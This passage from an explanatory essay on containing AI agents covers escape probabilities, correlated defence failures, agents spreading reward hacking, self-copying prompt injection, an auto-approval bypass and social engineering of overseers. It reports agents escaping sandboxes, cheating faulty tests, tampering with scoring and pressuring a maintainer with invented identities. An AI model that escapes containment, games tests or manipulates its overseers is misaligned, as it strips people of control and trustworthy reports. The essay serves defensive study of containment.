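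The paper also describes a gap between the rules people want and the requests a monitor receives. "Disclose nothing sensitive" is a rule about meaning, but the monitor receives requests to open a file or send some bytes. Ordinary systems divide enforcement between layers. The kernel decides which folders a browser may write to, and the browser decides which website receives which cookie. An agent turns a sentence directly into shell commands, leaving no layer in between where an engineer could enforce the rule.

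The component's job also tends to grow. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access was now routine. Anthropic divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training has reduced the chance, but each new permission increases the possible damage. A company therefore has to test its container again when the component's job grows.

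### The price of finding a flaw

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that nobody can reliably estimate the work needed to find an unknown bug. But many companies have assumed that it takes more work than an ordinary thief can do.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every completed run. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the cost of the quickest run at about $50. A professional tester would charge more than that for half a day. A real, defended company would be harder to break into, because the models had their safeguards switched off, faced no defenders and got a head start from a setup error.

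The document company can run the same kind of search before it puts the agent to work, by placing a strong model in the microVM and telling it to escape. Thirty attempts at $168 each would cost about $5,000. If none succeeds, that is evidence only about the flaws this model could find, and a better model may appear within months.

Removing features from the container has a more lasting effect, because nobody can exploit a part that isn't there. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Trail of Bits' finding that even a display gives an agent more parts of a virtual machine to attack. The document agent doesn't need a display, so its virtual machine can omit one.

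### A small chance repeated many times

An agent with a 0.1% chance of escaping in each run has a 63% chance of escaping at least once in 1,000 independent runs (1 − 0.999^1,000). The table compares 1,000 runs with a year's work at the document company, which receives 1,000 uploads a day.

| Chance of escape per run | Over 1,000 runs | Over 365,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
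| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 3.6% |

To keep the yearly risk below 1%, the company must keep the risk per run to about 1 in 36 million or less. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take roughly 110 million clean test runs.

Real runs are not independent, because they share a sandbox and often a task. If the sandbox has no flaw that the model can find, a thousand runs will all fail to escape. If it has one, a run that escapes will probably be followed by others. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests shows this clustering. According to company figures quoted by Willison (2026), Claude attacked real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and four of the six affected the same organisation. Internet access was open by mistake, so these runs don't measure how often a barrier fails. But they show that an average over many tasks can hide one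 task that accounts for most of the attacks.

A limit on attempts also has to cover all the agents together. Ending a session after two blocked actions does little good if the company starts a thousand sessions a day, each with two new tries at the same barrier.

### Copies that influence each other

The agents on OpenAI's message board shared discoveries that each would otherwise have had to make alone. Agents can also make each other more or less willing to break a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

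In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the shared record (34%) still cheated. They had seen a method there that passed the faulty test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated after the same three rounds.

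These results are about cheating on a test, which is very different from breaking out of a microVM. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect depends on the model too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

One result supports the practice of starting a new agent for every upload. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated on 39%.

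The cryptographer Matthew Green sees a larger danger in such exchanges because, he argues, the July incident contained both parts of a computer worm: text that takes over an agent, and an agent that passes the text to the next one (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, quoted by Willison). Email and shared documents could spread the text in place of OpenAI's package service. Green also writes that OpenAI researchers have demonstrated prompt injections that copy themselves, though he knows of none outside the laboratory.

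The document agent can't pass on such text in its request for a better scan, because it chooses only 12 bits of that request. But the PDF may carry a hostile line from an upload into the archive. If an employee later asks an AI assistant to summarise the archive, the line could influence that assistant too.

### Layers that miss the same things

Suppose three layers of defence each miss one hostile action in ten. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets through all three is

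0.1³ = 0.001, or one in 1,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause that defeats all three at once. The share becomes

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or about one in 93

Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to one in 99, while halving the shared part without adding a layer would reduce it to about one in 171.

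In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

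Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected from their separate failure rates if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Some of the students had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer after rounding. Others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs.

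The published counts also show how much a vote would have helped. A single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million. If three of the programs vote, and the vote fails whenever two of them are wrong, the average falls to about 37. That is a useful improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about one.

The same problem arises when one AI model monitors another. The students shared a specification and a similar education. An agent and its monitor from the same developer may share most of their training data, so it is reasonable to expect their errors to overlap at least as much. If training has given the agent an unwanted goal, a monitor built from the same model may have that goal too.

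An attacker can also look for inputs that defeat every layer, which random testing doesn't do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks developed separately against a model and its guard could be combined to get past both. A monitor should therefore be paired with a different kind of defence, such as a kernel rule that blocks network access. The wording of an input can't change what the kernel rule blocks, although both defences will fail together if the agent takes over the machine that runs them.

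One layer of defense can also block another. Willison describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's automatic approval mode. Rehberger says the attack works about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the approval mode blocked the command, even though it had allowed the program to start.

### Talking to the people in charge

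Early writers on AI containment often worried more about people than about software. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in two text conversations and both times persuaded the other player to let it out. He never published the conversations, so others can learn little from them about how he did it.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy took a more practical view in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They proposed sandbox software for studying intelligent programs and said it should guard against social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), information leaks and attacks from inside the container. Others suggested running the AI's whole computation in encrypted form. The online essay *the pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing ai* notes that this is generally expensive and argues that developers are very unlikely to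 do it. It also reports that earlier writers commonly thought social engineering would probably be the main way such a box fails.

*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* points out that every new channel between researchers and a confined AI, even a tool for inspecting its internals, gives the AI another way to influence them. Whether a channel is worth opening depends on how efficiently it informs the researchers, how capable the AI is and how secure the rest of the box is.

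In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents of 2026, no agent is known to have talked its operators into releasing it. The closest case is the agent that invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. But staff made serious mistakes without any persuasion. In *ai safety vs security*, Alderson quotes Anthropic's admission that reviewers sometimes dismissed their monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long.

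An agent can also influence people by controlling what they learn. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days to go through the message board and 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that the investigators don't believe that agent deceived them but can't confirm this.

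The employee who handles the document company's failed uploads faces a small version of this problem. If the agent can attach a written explanation, it can recommend that the employee approve something. The company can instead restrict the agent to a fixed list of reasons and have the employee open the original upload in a sandbox.

### A proof that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) presents a mathematical objection to containment. It considers a checker that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people. No such checker can exist, because it could be used to determine whether a given program finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. For the same reason, no tool can detect every program that emails the archive.

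The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to document converters, which people confine every day. They can do so because a container doesn't need to predict what a program will do. A microVM without a network connection blocks every attempt to connect, whatever the code would have done next. If the host stops the agent after ten minutes, nobody has to determine whether it would ever have finished. A container may also block some harmless actions, whereas the checker in the proof has to be right every time.

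The objection still partly holds for harm that comes through a permitted output. Rules about files and connections cannot determine whether a finished PDF will mislead its reader. Blocking the output as well would prevent that harm, but the company would then get no PDF.

Some researchers have designed much stricter containers than the ones companies use now. James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali have proposed Guillotine, virtual machine software for containing AI models that may turn against their operators (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). It would run without outside network connections, use hardware to enforce its limits and have fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant. This design could suit the study of a dangerous model, but it would rule out most of the work companies buy agents to do.

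### Better barriers or better motives

The incidents of 2026 divided researchers over where to put their effort. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* blames the way OpenAI built its barriers and sees three advantages in explicit security policies. People can explain each decision by pointing to a rule. They can check the rules and the enforcement against a specification, as well as trying known attacks. And they can tighten a policy without losing earlier gains:

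if allowed(new) ⊆ allowed(old), then everything the old policy blocked stays blocked

This holds as long as the rules keep their meaning and the enforcement works. Training guarantees neither condition, as Google found when it accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning.

There is good evidence that the barriers were poor. Green points out that when OpenAI rebuilt the package service after the July outage, it did not fix a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, thinks a freely available model from 2025 with suitable tools could have escaped in a similar way, and that the attack surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. In *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calls for contained systems with "limits we can test".

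Cotra told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". A company can improve its sandboxes, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives, they will search hard for the remaining holes. The agents kept studying the scorer even after they had found the answers. Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can replace it. Cotra proposes a science of training models that have no motive to cheat, with minimum standards for every developer.

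Events since July give this view some support. Green reports that in September, after OpenAI had begun strengthening its barriers, the company paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a chatbot on an outside server.

The two positions are closer than they sound. The paper leaves deceptive models outside its scope and accepts that good training reduces the burden on other defences, while Cotra objects to relying on barriers alone. They differ mainly on whether engineers can repair barriers as fast as models get better at finding holes in them. Engineers have a realistic chance of removing the flaws that matter from a small barrier that rarely changes, such as a verified kernel or a microVM with no network. They probably don't have that chance with a large shared service that developers update every week, and useful agents tend to need such services.

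A simple calculation shows why both kinds of work matter:

chance of escape per run = chance that the agent tries × chance that a try succeeds

If an agent tries to escape its sandbox in 1% of runs and succeeds in a tenth of those, the chance of escape is 0.1% per run, and the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 independent runs is 63%. Making either the attempt rate or the success rate ten times smaller reduces the 63% to 9.5%, and doing both reduces it to 1%. A more capable model can raise the success rate even if the sandbox stays the same.

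The second factor is also easier to measure, because testers can tell a model to escape and count how often it succeeds. To measure the first, they have to find out whether the model tries to escape when nobody has asked it to, and it may behave differently if it recognises the test. The document company rents its model and can't retrain it. It can choose a supplier with a good record, but beyond that it can mostly just make an attempt less likely to succeed.
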